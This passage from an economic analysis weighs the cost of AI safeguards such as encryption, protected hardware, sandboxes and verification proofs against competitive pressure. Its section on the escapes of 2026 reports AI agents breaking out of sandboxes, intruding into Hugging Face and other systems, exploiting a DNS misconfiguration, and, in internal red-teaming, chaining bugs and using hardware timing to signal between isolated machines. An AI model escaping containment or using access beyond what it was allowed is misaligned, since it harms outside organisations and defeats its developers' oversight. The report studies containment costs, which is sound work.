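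The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know how capable the others are, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

The risk also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting safety. At µ = 10, full safety lowers a team's score by one point while capabilities span ten points, and the risk for two teams with e = 1 falls from 67% to about 10%. Competition in this model therefore mostly eliminates protection that greatly lowers a team's score. The model leaves out customers, laws and any chance to change course during the race, all of which affect what real developers buy.

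### Would anyone accept a tenfold cost?

*FHE can't save us* argues that no developer under competitive pressure would accept even a tenfold increase in training compute, a figure it describes as very optimistic for encrypted training. It adds that investors fund AI companies to deploy models, and that a model kept isolated earns no revenue.

The previous section's conversion of overhead into delay supports the claim about compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an overhead of k = 10 delays a developer by 17 months, while a six-month lead is only enough to offset k = 2.2.

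A leader may have somewhat more room than that, because followers learn from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months. Even a 12-month delay corresponds only to k = 5. The six-month gap is an assumption, and nobody knows the real one, but a developer would need an unusually long lead to stay ahead at k = 10.

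At a much smaller overhead, k = 1.12, a developer loses only 26 days of a six-month lead. OpenAI has accepted a larger overhead on part of its work without waiting for its competitors. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires its new monitoring, which has the 20% overhead mentioned earlier, for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did this only after a serious incident, described below, but its decision shows that competition doesn't rule out every noticeable overhead.

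### Protection that customers and owners want

A developer has much less reason to avoid a safeguard if customers will pay for it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that the safety tax may be small or nonexistent in markets where only safe systems sell. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but crashed often.

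Confidential inference has a similar market among customers who would not otherwise send their data to a cloud service. A small price increase can cover the cost of protected hardware. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent on compute to serve paying customers. At that ratio, a price increase of about 0.4% would cover a 3% overhead, and about 9% would cover k = 1.6, for hardware protection with standard software. Homomorphic encryption at k = 10,000 would multiply the price by more than 1,400.

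Companies have mostly deployed protected hardware, as one would expect from these prices. Meta introduced Private Processing in 2025 so that WhatsApp could summarize messages with AI without Meta being able to read them. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, later that year. NVIDIA markets its confidential mode to businesses that want to protect customer data or model weights, and points them to American health-privacy rules and European data-protection law. Belfort's homomorphic encryption service, by contrast, is still a preview for test data.

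A developer also has a commercial reason to protect its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, partly because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met their targets and could return to their earlier work.

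Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. The cost of these measures is mostly fixed. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, 150 engineers cost about $19 million for three months. A 3% overhead on all of Anthropic's compute would have cost about $135 million over those three months. This comparison leaves out the researchers' time and the delayed features, which may have cost more than the engineers. Still, it helps explain why a developer might improve access controls before it encrypts all its computation.

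Sandboxes are even easier to justify, because developers need them for training anyway. Developers have a commercial incentive to make them fast and reliable, but that incentive may not be enough to make them escape-proof. Amazon's training sandboxes, for example, share a kernel with their host.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. They had been told there was no connection.

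A stronger sandbox might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it would not have helped with Anthropic's incidents unless somebody had also checked the network settings. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the settings before every evaluation and to let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. This requires staff time and some extra compute, but it doesn't slow the evaluation itself.

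Both companies also stopped some work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August.

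Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to get outside its restricted environment. OpenAI paused its frontier training again, until 1 October.

During that pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the training environment. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that this took hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from microVMs by combining several bugs, while others sent messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI contributed fixes to gVisor, the Linux kernel and other software. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 500 billion tokens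 would cost $2.5 million, which is little for a company that has committed about $50 billion to compute this year. But the testing has become a recurring cost. OpenAI says it has reserved "substantial compute" to continue it, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

Containing a capable agent therefore costs more than the sandbox overheads in the earlier section. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now combines sandboxes and virtual machines with a network cut off from the internet, and it also monitors the models. Its agents train on saved copies of web pages, which take work to collect and maintain.

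Other organisations bore part of the cost of OpenAI's earlier, weaker isolation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Each may have had to investigate what the agents did and repair any damage. OpenAI would not count those costs when deciding how much isolation to buy unless it expected to pay compensation or lose business.

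### A pause compared with a standing overhead

A pause that stops all of a developer's training for two weeks removes 3.8% of the year's training, as much as an overhead of k = 1.04 would over the whole year. Adding the 11 days in September raises the loss to 6.8%, or k = 1.07.

This is similar to the cost of better isolation. In Amazon's training runs, doubling the resources of every sandbox would have added a cost equal to 1.7 to 4.0% of the cost of the GPUs. If that paid for isolation strong enough to prevent one two-week pause a year, the developer would roughly break even, before counting any avoided harm to outsiders.

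The calculation probably overstates the compute that OpenAI lost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. GPUs meant for the paused runs could have done some of this work instead. However, a developer can plan for a constant overhead, while a sudden pause may delay its most important run. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, its largest run was still on hold, and it stayed on hold for another ten days. OpenAI also had to investigate the attack, which experts consulted by Fortune estimated took between $4 million and $15 million of compute.

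Stronger isolation also might not have prevented the pauses. September's escape came after about two months of improvements. If better sandboxes prevent only half of all pauses, a developer that considers only its own costs should be willing to pay half as much for them as it would if they prevented every pause. OpenAI paid for its pauses and then also took on the ongoing costs of monitoring and stronger isolation.

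Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that a company acting alone would gain enough from disconnecting its data centres from the internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites his argument that this would practically require research teams to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI has since taken the less drastic step of removing live internet access for frontier models during training, but some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so two close competitors took similar steps though no rule forced them to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warns that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last.

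### Rules that bind every competitor

A rule that requires all developers to use protection removes the disadvantage of being the only one to use it. If every developer trains at k = 1.12, each finishes 26 days later and their order stays the same. In the race model, a fixed safety level lowers every team's score by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins and no team has to fear that a rival will reduce safety to get ahead.

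The absolute cost remains, and in practice it would differ between developers. A large developer with its own engineers might meet a confidential-computing requirement at k = 1.03, while a small one using standard software might need k = 1.6, so the rule would increase the large developer's advantage. Developers in countries without the rule would gain an advantage over both. At k = 10,000, a requirement to encrypt training would in effect ban frontier models, even if it applied worldwide.

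A required overhead can also change how much developers spend on other safety measures. If it applies to all compute, it acts like a higher price for compute. Jensen and colleagues study such a price increase in a race between identical developers that divide their compute between safety and performance. The increase reduces the chance of disaster only if θ > α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to keep a more capable system safe. If α and β are equal, this condition means that a 1% gain in performance must reduce safety by more than 1%. Otherwise the higher price reduces safety, because developers also buy less compute for safety work, and any direct benefit of the required protection would have to outweigh this effect. Jensen and colleagues checked the result by solving many numerical examples but did not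 prove it.

When chips are limited, the compute that the rule uses must also be taken from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Slower research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. In Gan's scenario, taking the compute from research does less harm if research uses more than 64% of a developer's compute. Below that share, taking it from customers does less harm, provided they can use the compute that research eventually frees. At one developer, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. The result depends on extra safety compute producing lasting knowledge, so it applies only partly to encryption or attestation, whose overhead produces none.

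Existing laws leave the choice of method to the developer. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law names homomorphic encryption, cryptographic proofs or attested hardware, so a developer may be able to comply through access controls and physical security, which would keep k close to 1.

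Six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments requires encryption or attestation. An auditor could ask for attested hardware or for proofs of randomly chosen replies, but the accord sets no legal penalty for refusing.

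### Proofs between rival states

A company's customers can usually rely on contracts, auditors and courts instead of cryptographic proofs, but two rival states have no court that both trust to enforce an agreement on AI. Checking declared computations by re-running them takes little compute, but it requires weights that neither state wants to reveal. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify an agreement can itself threaten a country's security. A zero-knowledge proof reduces this problem by keeping the weights secret. A state might accept an overhead that a company would reject, because the alternative is to give away military or commercial secrets.

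Proofs could also avoid a danger of inspection. In the race model, risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable the teams are, but an inspector who sees an AI model learns how advanced it is and may report that the rival is closer than expected. A proof that a state has kept to a compute limit reveals much less.

In Gan's model, the cost of verification could end an agreement between two countries to pause frontier development. Each country pays to monitor the other, and they keep cooperating only as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret training programme costs no more than either gains from the agreement. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up with the frozen frontier in less and less time. The leader would have 12 months to respond at the start, but only 5.74 months after two years. In the baseline, monitoring becomes too expensive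 once the response time falls below 6.89 months.

| Cost of monitoring | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 months |
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Twice the baseline | It can't start |

The scenario is illustrative, so its exact dates mean little. Its general result is more useful, because it implies that more efficient proofs or attestation could make possible an agreement that would otherwise take too many resources to monitor. The need for monitoring grows as the countries' compute becomes more equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger of revealing secrets, so the model leaves out the main advantage of proofs over ordinary inspections.

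Proving an entire large training run is impractical even for states. At FlashProve's overhead, proving a run like Grok 4's would cost about $50 billion, roughly a twentieth of annual US defence spending. A government could afford this, but the proof would occupy 200,000 H100s for 14 years, and nobody has yet built a proof system for training on that scale. Proving a random sample of a model's replies is already much more practical, and attested hardware could verify training if the states solved the problems of physical attacks and trust in an American manufacturer.

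Neither method can detect a data centre that a state has not declared. The pause that Gan analyses therefore also relies on inspectors who count chips and audit data centres, so that a state can't train a model on computers its rival doesn't know about.
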